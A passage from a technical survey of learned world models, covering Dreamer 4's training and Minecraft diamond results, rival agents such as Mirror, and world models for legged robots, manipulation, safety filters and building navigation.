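Suppose one latent number is 1 when a door is open and −1 when it is shut, and the door is open with probability 0.7. The starting noise carries no information about the door, so if it is 0, the network's best estimate of the clean number is the average, 0.4. A single step lands there, which gives a blurred door. With two steps, the first only reaches 0.2. A value of 0.2 at the halfway point is more likely if the door is open, so the network's estimate rises to 0.68, and the second step lands there. With four steps, a starting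 value of 0 ends at 1.00 and a starting value of −1 ends at −1.00. If the steps are small enough, any starting value above −0.52 ends at 1 and any value below it ends at −1. Since 70% of draws from a standard normal distribution lie above −0.52, the model shows an open door in seven rollouts out of ten.

Real frames need many more steps than this. Dreamer 4's starting design took 64 per frame and produced 0.8 frames a second on one graphics processor, far short of the 20 at which *Minecraft* runs. Shortcut models reduce the number of steps by also giving the network the step size d. At the smallest size, the network learns by flow matching. At every larger size, its target is the average velocity of its own two half-size steps. In the door example, two quarter steps from 0 have velocities of 0.40 and 0.45, so the target for one half step is about 0.42. By repeating this up to the full distance,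 an ideal network learns to go from 0 to 1.00 in one step. Dreamer 4 uses four steps per frame.

Shortcut forcing combines this with diffusion forcing, the practice of training on noisy past frames. Hafner and colleagues also trained the network to predict the clean frame instead of the velocity. The velocity contains the noise, and small errors in reproducing such fine-grained detail build up over a long video. They also gave less weight to very noisy examples, from which the network can learn little more than the average frame.

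They tested the design by adding the changes one after another and training each version for 48 hours. They measured quality by the Fréchet video distance between generated and real clips, where lower is better.

| Version | Frames per second | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion forcing, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| The same with 4 steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| + shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| + predicting the clean frame, with the loss measured on it | 9.1 | 151 |
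| + less weight on noisy examples | 9.1 | 102 |
| + mostly short training sequences, some long | 9.1 | 80 |
| + cheaper attention and extra memory tokens | 28.9 | 91 |
| + four times as many tokens per frame | 21.4 | 57 |

Reducing the computation used for attention made the videos slightly worse, but it freed enough time to represent each frame in more detail, which more than made up for the loss.

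### Three phases of training

In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learns the tokenizer and then the predictor from video, with actions where the recordings have them.

The second phase turns the world model into an agent. The researchers insert extra tokens that specify which of 20 tasks to do, such as mining iron ore or crafting a stick, and train the network to predict the human player's next actions and the reward from these tokens. The tokens can read everything else in the network, but nothing else can read them. Otherwise the model might learn that an instruction to mine a diamond makes diamonds appear. Half of the training sequences come from successful attempts at a task, and the policy learns only from these. The video predictor learns only from the other half, an unselected sample, because a model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often.

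The third phase is imagination training, with λ-returns as in DreamerV3. Unlike in DreamerV3, the policy update depends only on whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so that tasks with large returns don't dominate the others. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the one from the second phase. This should also limit exploitation of the model, since a policy that acts much like the human players will mostly stay in situations the recordings cover. Only the small policy and value networks change in this phase.

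### The offline diamond test

The recordings were 2,541 hours of *Minecraft* played by contractors for Video PreTraining (VPT), an OpenAI project. Hafner and colleagues tested each trained agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a new world with no items. A fixed list of 25 instructions guided the agent from collecting its first logs to mining a diamond.

The researchers compared Dreamer 4 with VPT's offline agent, which had also learned from 270,000 hours of web video, and with three agents that imitate the recordings, a method called behavioural cloning. These three were a network trained from scratch, a vision-language-action model built on Gemma 3 (Google's model of images and text), and Dreamer 4 after its second phase. The figures are the percentages of episodes in which each agent obtained the item.

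| | VPT | Cloning from scratch | Gemma 3 | World model + cloning | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

The last two columns separate the two ways the world model helped. Up to the stone pickaxe, nearly all the gain came from the representations, the internal features the network learned by predicting video. Cloning on top of these features succeeded 89.4% of the time, and imagination training added less than one percentage point. For the iron pickaxe, the representations raised success from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagination training raised it to 29.0%. Imagination training also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It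 therefore mattered most late in the chain, where good examples in the recordings are presumably rarer.

Some of the success came from the list of instructions. Without it, the share of episodes in which cloning from scratch made a stone pickaxe fell from 53.8% to 8.8%, and the share for cloning on the world model's features fell from 89.4% to 38.4%. Because the researchers supplied the order of the steps, the test gives little evidence about whether the agent could have worked out a plan of this length.

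The diamond figure is based on seven successful episodes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. The result against Gemma 3 is more reliable, but the two models had different preparation. Gemma 3 had much more pretraining, but on general material, whereas the world model had trained on *Minecraft* itself. A more serious limitation is that every rival learned by imitation, and no model-free method in the comparison learned from rewards in the same recordings. The experiment therefore shows that imagination training improves on imitation, but not whether it improves on other kinds of offline reinforcement learning.

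### Learning from video without actions

Videos of people doing things are plentiful but rarely include a record of the exact actions. To find out how much of that record a world model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but hid the actions for most of it. They then gave the model unseen recordings and measured how closely its next 16 frames matched the real ones. They used peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures errors pixel by pixel, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns. They scaled the scores so that a model trained with no actions gets 0% and one trained with all of them gets 100%.

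| Video with actions | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |

In a second experiment, the training data included video from all three of the game's dimensions but actions from only one. The Overworld has forests and oceans, the Nether is full of lava and red rock, and the End is yellow with black towers. With actions from the Overworld alone, the model's predictions for the other two dimensions scored 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM, on the same scale.

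The model had evidently learned what the controls do separately from what the surroundings look like. But the controls work the same way in all three dimensions, and 16 frames cover only 0.8 seconds. It is harder to use video of one body to teach a model about another, such as footage of people for a model of a robot with a gripper.

### Playing inside the model

The researchers also had a person play inside each model with a mouse and keyboard and try 16 tasks, such as building a wall, chopping a tree and riding a boat. This directly tests whether the model responds correctly to actions that nobody recorded. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and five in the large version of Oasis, a *Minecraft* model from Decart and Etched. The player completed none in the small version of Oasis or in a third model, Lucid. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures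 that nobody had built, because it had learned what usually follows in recordings better than the effect of a particular click.

Dreamer 4 is still far from a copy of the game. Its predictions stay consistent only within its 9.6-second memory, so a player who leaves a house for longer than that may not find it on returning. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change into others. These errors could matter more than a blurred landscape to an agent that needs three iron ingots to make a pickaxe, and they may be one reason success falls so steeply at the later steps.

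Researchers have since reproduced parts of the system. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), a team backed by the company Reactor released the full training code for a *Minecraft* world model of this design in July 2026. Hansen (2026), in *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch*, published trained tokenizers and predictors for 30 tasks. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers all three phases, including imagination training, but so far only on one small task, catching a ball in a cup. None of these projects repeats the diamond test. The designers haven't published how they cut the recordings into tasks or when the agent moves on to its next instruction, so anyone trying to repeat the test will have to work out those details.

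*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (October 2026) trained a policy in a world model for much longer stretches than Dreamer's rollouts allow. The policy learned a battle game with ten heroes from imagined games of 1,400 steps, compared with the usual 15 to 20. At first it won no real games. The researchers then repeatedly retrained the world model on the policy's latest real games, which corrected the model in the situations that the policy sought out, and kept the policy close to its best version so far. After that, it won 70.2% of its real games when playing one of the two sides. Long rollouts can therefore work, but only with fresh real experience, which Dreamer 4's offline setting rules out.

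### Strong agents without a world model

The strongest challenge to Dreamer 4 on Dreamer 4's own test comes from Mirror, which Ryu, Chen and colleagues present in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026). Mirror has two networks. A video planner with 14 billion parameters uses the game so far to generate the next frames as a good player would see them. A second network then works out which action leads from the current frame to the planned one. The planner takes no action as input, so it can't compare the results of two possible actions and isn't a world model in LeCun's sense.

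Trained offline on the VPT recordings with their actions, Mirror found a diamond in 5.5% of 128 episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. Ryu and colleagues attribute the result to the division of labour. They argue that Dreamer 4 depends on scarce data with actions for both its policy and its prediction of consequences, whereas Mirror's planner learns what to do and how the world behaves from video without actions. This is plausible, but other differences between the systems could also explain the result. Mirror's planner is seven times the size of all of Dreamer 4 and started from a model NVIDIA had trained on other video. The two teams also used different methods to give the agent its next instruction. Dreamer 4 itself can learn most of its world model from video without actions, although the diamond agent didn't do so.

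Mirror can also learn without recorded actions. It starts with an untrained action network, tries to follow the planner's frames, and records each action it takes and what happens next. Even an attempt that fails to follow the plan is a correct example of what an action does. As the network improves, the agent gets further into the task and meets new situations to learn from. After 140 hours of play, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes. DreamerV3 had rewards and simplified controls but no human video to learn from, and it made one in 1.7% of episodes after the same amount of play.

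| Agent | World model | Human data | Hours of its own play | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | yes | none | 1,400 | 0.4% of episodes, in a simplified game |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | no | 2,500 hours with actions, 270,000 of web video | 194,000 | yes, and diamond pickaxes |
| Dreamer 4 | yes | 2,541 hours with actions | none | 0.7% |
| Mirror, offline | no | about 3,000 hours with actions | none | 5.5% |
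| Mirror, self-improving | no | 2,946 hours of video without actions | 140 | none |

The model-free VPT agent progressed further through the game than either Dreamer agent, but it needed about 140 times as much play as DreamerV3 and used 720 graphics processors for nine days. Agents can get diamonds without a world model, though having one clearly reduces the amount of play needed in this game.

In Scientific American (2025), Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, named killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, as a bigger target than diamonds. Language-model agents reached it first. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of Google's model in a new world with a single instruction, to defeat the dragon. The agents had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. In that time they wrote 2,783 short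 programs and died 605 times. The computation cost about $520 at list prices.

These agents faced a different problem from Dreamer 4's. Their programs used Mineflayer, a library for *Minecraft* bots that gives the exact position of every nearby block, including those hidden behind rock, and finds routes automatically. The agents never had to interpret an image or hold down a mouse button. They also played on the Easy setting, and Faldor and colleagues describe only one run. But they had to plan over thousands of steps themselves, whereas Dreamer 4 was given its plan as a list of instructions.

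The run also bears on LeCun's complaint that language-model agents can't predict the results of their actions. One agent needed to find an underground fortress. A certain item flies towards the fortress when thrown, so the agent threw it from two places, calculated where the two paths would cross, and came within 43 metres of the right room. It made this prediction using an explicit model of the situation, which it wrote as code. On the other hand, the team fought the dragon for hours before one agent pointed out that crystals on the surrounding towers kept healing it. This is common knowledge among players and was almost certainly in Gemini's training text, but the agents hadn't accounted for it in their plans.

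## From games to physical robots

When one of the Gemini agents died in *Minecraft*, the game put it back in the world unharmed, but a robot that falls down a staircase may not work again. Physical settings also differ from games in how trials restart, what the sensors miss and how long conditions stay the same. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these differences.

### What a game leaves out

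A single robot gains only one hour of experience per hour, and its motors wear out in the process. Accidents are a bigger problem than wear. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a walking policy for the four-legged ANYmal D while the robot kept collecting experience. The robot failed more than 20 times on average, mostly because the policy exploited small errors in the world model. They trained in simulation because collisions could have damaged the real robot.

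Unlike a physical robot's environment, a game also restarts by itself and keeps score. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues had to move their four-legged robot whenever it reached the edge of the training area. They also tied a soft object to a robot arm's gripper with string, so that the object was less likely to get stuck in the corner of a bin. The reward had to come from sensors. For example, a gripper that closes only partway has probably caught something. Such rewards are rare at first, and one arm practised for about two hours before it began to improve.

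Cameras often miss details that determine the outcome of a robot's actions. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) simulated a robot arm that tilts one block to slide a second block onto a third. Even with mass and friction fixed, a difference in tilt too small to see in the images could change where the block landed. A DreamerV3 policy succeeded in 43% of trials. Adding a safety filter that considered the average predicted outcome raised this to 60%, and a filter that considered the worst plausible outcome instead raised it to 81%.

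Contact and friction vary from one object to the next. Seo and Bajcsy took 100 successful recordings of a person steering a simulated robot arm and replayed the same actions from the same starting positions under 20 settings of mass, friction and bounciness. The replays succeeded only 33% of the time, and ten recordings did not fail in any of the 20 settings.

A robot's joints take time to respond to commands. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that joints in the recording Li and colleagues released with their model followed each command about 80 milliseconds, or four control steps, later. The recording came from a simulator, but a delayed motor controller would produce the same lag. A model that receives only the latest measurements and command can't tell which earlier commands are still taking effect. Li and colleagues therefore give their model the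 previous 32 steps, and longer histories lowered its prediction error up to a point. The lag also makes timing mistakes easy to miss. Singh found that the released evaluation code feeds each command to the model one step late, but noticed this only after running the model with separately written code.

Recordings that include actions are scarce. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on more than a million hours of video without recorded actions, then used fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements.

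Conditions also change after training. One of the arms in *DayDreamer* learned at night beside large windows. When the sun rose, shadows and bright streaks appeared in the camera image and the arm's performance collapsed. It needed about five more hours of training to recover. The four-legged robot adapted faster to physical disturbance. After Wu and colleagues began knocking it over with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

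### Learning on the robot

*DayDreamer* is the landmark early work on world models for physical robots. Wu and colleagues ran DreamerV2 on four robots, using the same settings for each and no simulator or demonstrations. One process trained the networks while another moved the robot, so the robot did not have to pause for training.

| Robot and task | Training | Dreamer | Model-free rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
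| Unitree A1, four legs: roll off its back, stand, walk | 1 hour | walked | SAC rolled over but didn't stand |
| UR5 arm: move three balls between bins | 8 hours | 2.5 balls a minute, close to a person with a joystick | Rainbow and PPO grasped balls and dropped them in the same bin |
| XArm: move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute, comparable to a person | Rainbow grasped and dropped it in the same bin |
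| Sphero Ollie, wheels: drive to a fixed spot | 2 hours | stopped near the goal | DrQ-v2 did about as well |

The A1 robot took 20 actions a second and learned to walk in about 72,000 steps, less than a tenth of the million steps DreamerV3 trained for on simulated robots. But the researchers had broken the task into stages, rewarding the robot first for being upright, then for the positions of its hips, shoulders and knees, and then for speed. The walking result comes from a single training run.

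The other algorithms trained for the same few hours as Dreamer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that Rainbow and PPO needed more experience than a real arm could provide. The results therefore support the claim that Dreamer learns faster, except on the Sphero task, where a model-free method did as well. The Sphero looks the same from every side, so the agent had to infer the robot's heading from past images, a problem where a model with memory should help.

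### Walking in a learned simulator

Li and colleagues did not use the physical robot in training. Their Robotic World Model predicts 45 measurements of the ANYmal's body, including its speed, its joint angles and the direction of gravity, and uses no camera. During training it predicts eight steps in a row from its own output. The policy then learns with PPO on 4,096 imagined robots at a time, in rollouts of 100 steps (two seconds).

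For comparison, the researchers also trained a PPO policy directly in a physics simulator.

| | World model | Physics simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated steps | 6 million | 250 million |
| Training time | 50 minutes for the model, 5 for the policy | 10 minutes |
| Real tracking reward | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The world model needed about a fortieth of the experience but more than five times the training time. All six million steps also came from a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that a world model can replace one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that well-tuned model-free learning still does better where a fast, accurate simulator exists. Their policies transferred to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, without further training. Dreamer, trained on the same walking task, did not produce a policy suitable for hardware, and they attribute this partly to its shorter rollouts.

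A follow-up, *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), used real data. The ANYmal walked inside a virtual fence for about an hour, following random speed commands, and recorded 180,000 time steps. The new model has five prediction heads, and the policy loses reward wherever they disagree. A penalty weight of 1 worked. With a weight of 0.5 or less, policies did well in the model but then collided with things or failed to walk. With a weight of 2 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved.

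A policy trained on the recordings ran on the real robot, but the recordings contain no falls because the robot could already walk when it made them. They also lack labels for which feet and knees are touching the ground, which the reward depends on, and training on real data alone was not fully stable. Li and colleagues suggest adding simulated recordings, although they had hoped to avoid using a simulator. The 2026 version of the work, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, presents the mixture of real and simulated data as a strength. According to the ETH Zurich project page, policies trained on both did better than model-free policies trained only in simulation.

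Singh's audit suggests that this kind of correction needs care. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and fine-tuned each on data from a different physics simulator. All 18 then predicted the new physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty fine-tuning steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this. In related tests, the failed policies strayed six to eight times as far from the training data as a working policy does, and accuracy on recordings doesn't measure how well a model predicts those states.

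A better check was to take a policy that could already walk and run it in each simulator. Ranking the 19 simulators (the original and its copies) by how well this policy followed speed commands gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well the policies trained in them walked, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Ranking them by prediction error one and eight steps ahead partly reversed that order. A team building its first model, however, has no walking policy to test with.

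Singh also found why the penalty is hard to set. Disagreement between the heads ranked the prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly underestimated their size. Only 4.6% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A penalty weight that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another. Singh had no robot and used a hand-built physics model, in which even the best policies from one set of tests fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. Nobody yet knows, therefore, whether the same fine-tuning would fail on hardware.

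### Planning with features learned from video

V-JEPA 2's encoder learns from ordinary video, without action data, by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on the 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID, a public collection made with Franka robot arms. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the next features from the current features and the movement of the gripper. Its training used no rewards or task descriptions.

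V-JEPA 2-AC uses the cross-entropy method to find movements whose predicted outcomes have features closest to those of a goal image, and it replans after every movement. On Franka arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a VLA that can also take a goal image, succeeded in at most 15% of trials with either object.

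The comparison with Octo doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems differ in their pretraining as well as in how they choose actions. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2-AC with the longer tasks by supplying images of intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper. The camera's position mattered too, because the model has to infer from the picture which way a command will move the arm. The researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

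### Improving a pretrained policy

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, use a world model to improve a robot policy that already works fairly well. Their method, LS-MBPO, leaves the VLA π0.5 unchanged and trains a small network to correct its actions. The obstacle is that π0.5 needs camera images, while the world model predicts only a latent state. Tang and colleagues avoid this by running π0.5 once per rollout:

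1. From a real image, π0.5 proposes 50 actions, which the method divides into ten blocks of five.
2. The correction network takes the latent state and the next block, and outputs a change to that block. The corrected block is the original plus β times the change, where β limits how far the network can depart from π0.5.
3. The world model predicts the latent state after the corrected block.
4. A detector, trained on successful recordings, gives a reward of 1 if the predicted state looks like a finished task and 0 otherwise.

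Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the blocks run out. Because 50 actions are too few to finish most tasks, the first rollouts start near the end of a task and later ones start progressively earlier. When the robot acts, it carries out one corrected block and then runs π0.5 again on a new image, without making any rollouts.

The table gives success rates in percent on simulated manipulation tasks. Latent-RL, the model-free comparison, trains the same kind of correction network on the same latent state with the same 100 practice attempts, but without imagined rollouts. The Dreamer agent uses the same blocks of actions, with an RSSM as its world model.

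| | π0.5 | Latent-RL | Dreamer | LS-MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 78.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Object | 87.2 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 73.6 | 75.2 | 77.6 | 84.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 52.0 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Adjust a bottle | 90.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Hammer a block | 82.5 | 86.3 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Press an alarm clock | 51.3 | 68.8 | 80.0 | 83.8 |

On average, Latent-RL improved on π0.5 by 7 points and LS-MBPO improved on it by 15, so imagined rollouts account for roughly half of LS-MBPO's gain. The comparison nearly isolates the value of prediction, but the world model's dynamics had also learned from 200 to 800 recorded attempts per task, while Latent-RL learned only from its own attempts. Some of the advantage may come from those recordings, which a model-free method could also have used.

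The rollouts helped only when the model was good enough. Tang and colleagues repeated the LIBERO Long test with a model trained, like LeWorldModel, to predict one step ahead, and the success rate fell to 61.4%, lower than Latent-RL's with no rollouts. When they trained the model on its own predictions and checked every prediction along the way, the success rate rose to 71.2%.

An earlier method, VLA-MBPO, generates video instead of latent states and retrains the entire VLA. It reached 64.4% on LIBERO Long after 12 hours of reinforcement learning on four H100 processors. LS-MBPO took 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card.

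Tang and colleagues also tested LS-MBPO on a physical two-armed robot, which had to put pens in a holder and plug in a charger. Over 20 trials of each task, LS-MBPO did better than π0.5 and the Dreamer version. The comparison with π0.5 doesn't separate the effect of the rollouts from the effect of the other training.

### Disturbances the robot can't see

Mass and friction don't appear in a camera image, but they affect the predictions of a model trained on many different objects. If a block sometimes slides and sometimes sticks after the same push, the RSSM's prior spreads its probability over both outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, scores an action by the worst outcome that is still plausible under this prior, whereas an ordinary planner uses the average predicted outcome.

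LUCID defines "plausible" with the KL divergence that trains the RSSM. If p is the model's prediction, LUCID considers any distribution q for which KL[q ‖ p] ≤ ε. Suppose the model gives a cup on a tilted tray a probability of 0.80 of staying put, 0.19 of sliding off and 0.01 of floating upwards. A q that puts all its probability on sliding has a KL of ln(1/0.19), or 1.7 nats, and one that puts it all on floating has a KL of 4.6. If ε is 2, LUCID plans for the slide and ignores the floating cup. Seo and Bajcsy set ε using 200 held-out recordings, so that the allowed set covers what happens without being much larger. A second check rejects latent states unlike any in the training data, because the model can give high probability to impossible ones.

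A safety filter built with LUCID watches a robot's normal policy and takes over when it predicts a failure. On the simulated block task with varying mass and friction, a DreamerV3 policy succeeded in 44% of trials with no filter and 45% with a filter based on average outcomes. With LUCID it succeeded in 73%, and failures fell from 54% to 19%. The two filters used the same world model, so the improvement came entirely from how they used its predictions. Without the check for unfamiliar states, success fell to zero because the filter predicted failure for almost every action.

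With the LUCID filter running, 77 of the 100 replayed recordings avoided failure in all 20 settings, up from ten, but the success rate, which counts finished tasks, rose only from 33% to 34%. On a physical Franka arm, the filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, the robot used LUCID to choose among actions proposed by its policy, and success rose from 35% to 70%.

### Four ways to cross the gap

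These projects differ in how they get from the available data to a working robot. Most simulation training varies the physics at random so that the real robot's physics resemble one more variation.

| Route | Example | Data from real robots | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn on the robot | DayDreamer | 1 to 10 hours per task | wear, and someone has to supervise |
| Simulate with varied physics | PPO for walking | none | needs a simulator that covers the real conditions |
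| Pretrain on unlabelled video | V-JEPA 2-AC | under 62 hours, from other laboratories | 16 seconds to choose each action, and a person supplies goal images |
| Combine simulated and real data | uncertainty-aware Robotic World Model | about one hour | more accurate predictions can still give worse policies |

Simulation is hard to beat for training a walking robot. Training in simulation took ten minutes, put no machine at risk and produced a controller that performed as well as the world model on the real robot. Engineers have also replaced parts of the simulator with models learned from data. Singh notes that a learned model of the ANYmal's motors narrows the gap between simulation and hardware.

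Simulation is less attractive for objects that are hard to describe in equations. Wu and colleagues chose a soft object for the XArm partly because it would be difficult to simulate, and Seo and Bajcsy's opening example is a fried egg sliding off an oily spatula. Learning from real recordings avoids the need for equations, but the recordings must include failures. The 3,000 or so recordings in Seo and Bajcsy's simulated task included failures, and LUCID's pessimism depends on them. Singh trained models on a recording of a robot that never fell, and the models almost never predicted a fall.

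Unlike the other routes, learning on the robot lets training continue when the light or the floor changes. LUCID prepares for bad conditions in advance, but only for those within the range covered by its model's training data. A robot could use both methods, although a fall during training would be just as dangerous.

### Robots that act without a rollout

Many of the most capable robot policies, including most VLAs, don't predict the future. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, say that such policies often struggle with long tasks and accumulating errors, and cite a growing body of work that attributes these problems to the lack of explicit prediction. π0.5's scores fit this view, since it succeeded on 52% of LIBERO Long tasks and on 74% to 87% in the other three groups. But they don't show that the lack of prediction is the cause, because any policy has more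 chances to make a mistake on a longer task.

World-action models add prediction to the policy itself. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, describe two main designs. In one, a single network generates the future observations o and the actions a together, from the history h and the instruction ℓ:

p(o, a | h, ℓ).

In the other, the system first imagines the future and then works out which actions would lead there:

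p(o | h, ℓ) · p(a | o, h).

The *Minecraft* agent Mirror uses the second design. Its main limitation, which the first design shares, is that its formula doesn't take a candidate action as input. A world-action model can compare actions only if it has also learned to predict what follows a given action, as LeWAM has.

Some world-action models predict video, while LeWAM predicts latent states. Developers who choose video can start from a large pretrained generator, but Wang and colleagues warn that such a model may produce a convincing video in which an object vanishes or a physically impossible grasp holds.

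Wang and colleagues note that some recent systems benefit mostly from being trained to predict, and gain little from predicting the future while they act. Dreamer 4 showed the same pattern on the easier *Minecraft* items. If this holds for robots, training a VLA to predict video could improve it even if it doesn't plan when it acts.

The physical evidence is inconclusive. In Fu and colleagues' tests on a real arm, LeWAM's policy ranked between Diffusion Policy and π0.5, but each method had only 90 trials, so chance could explain the differences. A more direct test would be to train the same network on the same recordings with and without the prediction loss, then run both versions on the robot. None of the robot studies described here does this, and none compares a world-action model on physical tasks with a VLA of the same size and pretraining.

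General-purpose language models are a newer alternative to learned world models. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes without a separate world model of the robot's body. This weakens the case that a robot needs one for tasks like these. However, the test can't show whether the model predicted the results of its actions internally, and a simulated body doesn't wear out, slip on an unfamiliar floor or break when it falls.

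## Navigating real buildings

A robot arm can usually see the cup it is picking up, but a robot looking for the kitchen in an unfamiliar building can't see its goal. It has to guess what lies behind a door, remember which rooms it has already searched, and commit to a route through several rooms before it has seen most of them. Hou and colleagues describe navigation as a task with severe partial observability, in which a world model lets an agent reason about spaces it can't yet see. Learned world models for navigation can also be compared with an established method, since engineers have long built robots that map a building and plan paths through it without using learned models.

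### Test settings, from mazes to offices

Synthetic mazes like those used to test PLDM take little compute to run and require long plans. But their corridors all look alike, so they can't test whether an agent has learned that kitchens tend to be near dining rooms.

Scanned buildings do contain such clues. The Matterport3D collection has about 10,800 panoramas with colour and depth from 90 buildings, and Gibson has scans of homes and offices. Habitat, a simulator, loads scans like these and renders what a camera would see from a given point. The scans are static, so nobody walks past or shuts a door. Some tests also simplify movement. *Pathdreamer* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used a Matterport3D task in which the agent jumps between fixed points about 2.25 metres apart, so it can't bump into a door frame.

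Recordings from real robots capture real lighting and real people, but they show only the results of the actions the robot took. If a planner turns left where the recorded robot turned right, the recording has no images of what would have happened. Researchers can only measure how closely the plan follows the recorded path, so a different route that was just as good counts as an error.

A robot in a real office or home faces all of these difficulties at once, but testing there is slow. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), 60 trials for each of three methods took 45 hours of robot time.

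### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within a set distance of the goal. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), that distance is typically three metres when the agent follows spoken or written directions. The tests described below use distances from half a metre to three metres, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

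A robot can also succeed after wandering through every room. To account for this, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i).

Here N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p_i is the distance the agent travelled.

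| Episode | Shortest path | Distance travelled | Reached the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | 10 m | yes | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6 m | 12 m | yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 m | 15 m | no | 0 |

The mean SPL is 1.30/3 = 0.43, and the success rate is 0.67. Dividing the mean SPL by the success rate gives 0.65, the average efficiency of the successful trips. According to the 2018 proposal, an SPL of 0.5 is good for complex environments that the agent has not seen before.

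SPL does not account for time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is often not the fastest, and that pausing or turning on the spot does not lower a robot's score. Computing for a minute before each move does not lower it either, which matters for some of the models below.

### Predicting the view around a corner

Pathdreamer takes one or more panoramas and a proposed path, and generates the panoramas the agent would see along it. One network predicts the depth of each pixel and the kind of object it belongs to, and another turns these predictions into a colour image. Pathdreamer also stores everything the agent has already seen as a 3D point cloud and projects it into each new view, so that walls already seen stay in place. For an unseen room, it samples from a learned prior, much as an RSSM does, so it can generate different versions of the same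 room.

Koh and colleagues trained Pathdreamer on 400,000 paths through Matterport3D buildings and tested it on following written directions in buildings it had never seen. At each step, an existing agent proposed many paths of up to three hops. A scoring network compared the images along each path with the directions, and the agent took the first hop of the highest-scoring path. The tests varied only the images the scoring network received for places the agent had not yet visited.

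| Images of unvisited places | Success (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest real image, repeated | 40.6 | 37.7 |
| Blank images | 41.9 | 38.8 |
| Pathdreamer's predictions | 50.4 | 47.3 |
| The true images | 59.3 | 55.8 |

Pathdreamer's predictions gave about half the benefit of actually seeing ahead. This is good evidence that prediction itself helps, because nothing else differed between the conditions compared. But the agent also received a graph of the points it could reach, which a robot in a new building would not have. Koh and colleagues also did not test the system on a robot.

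### A robot that explores by itself

de Tinguy, Remmery and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Navigate from Scratch using World Models and Curiosity*, put an RSSM on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and gave it no goal and no human demonstrations. The robot received a 64 × 64 camera image and could move forward 25 centimetres or turn 10 degrees. Its reward was the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, so a familiar corridor earned almost nothing and an unexplored room earned a lot. The policy trained in imagination to seek out such places.

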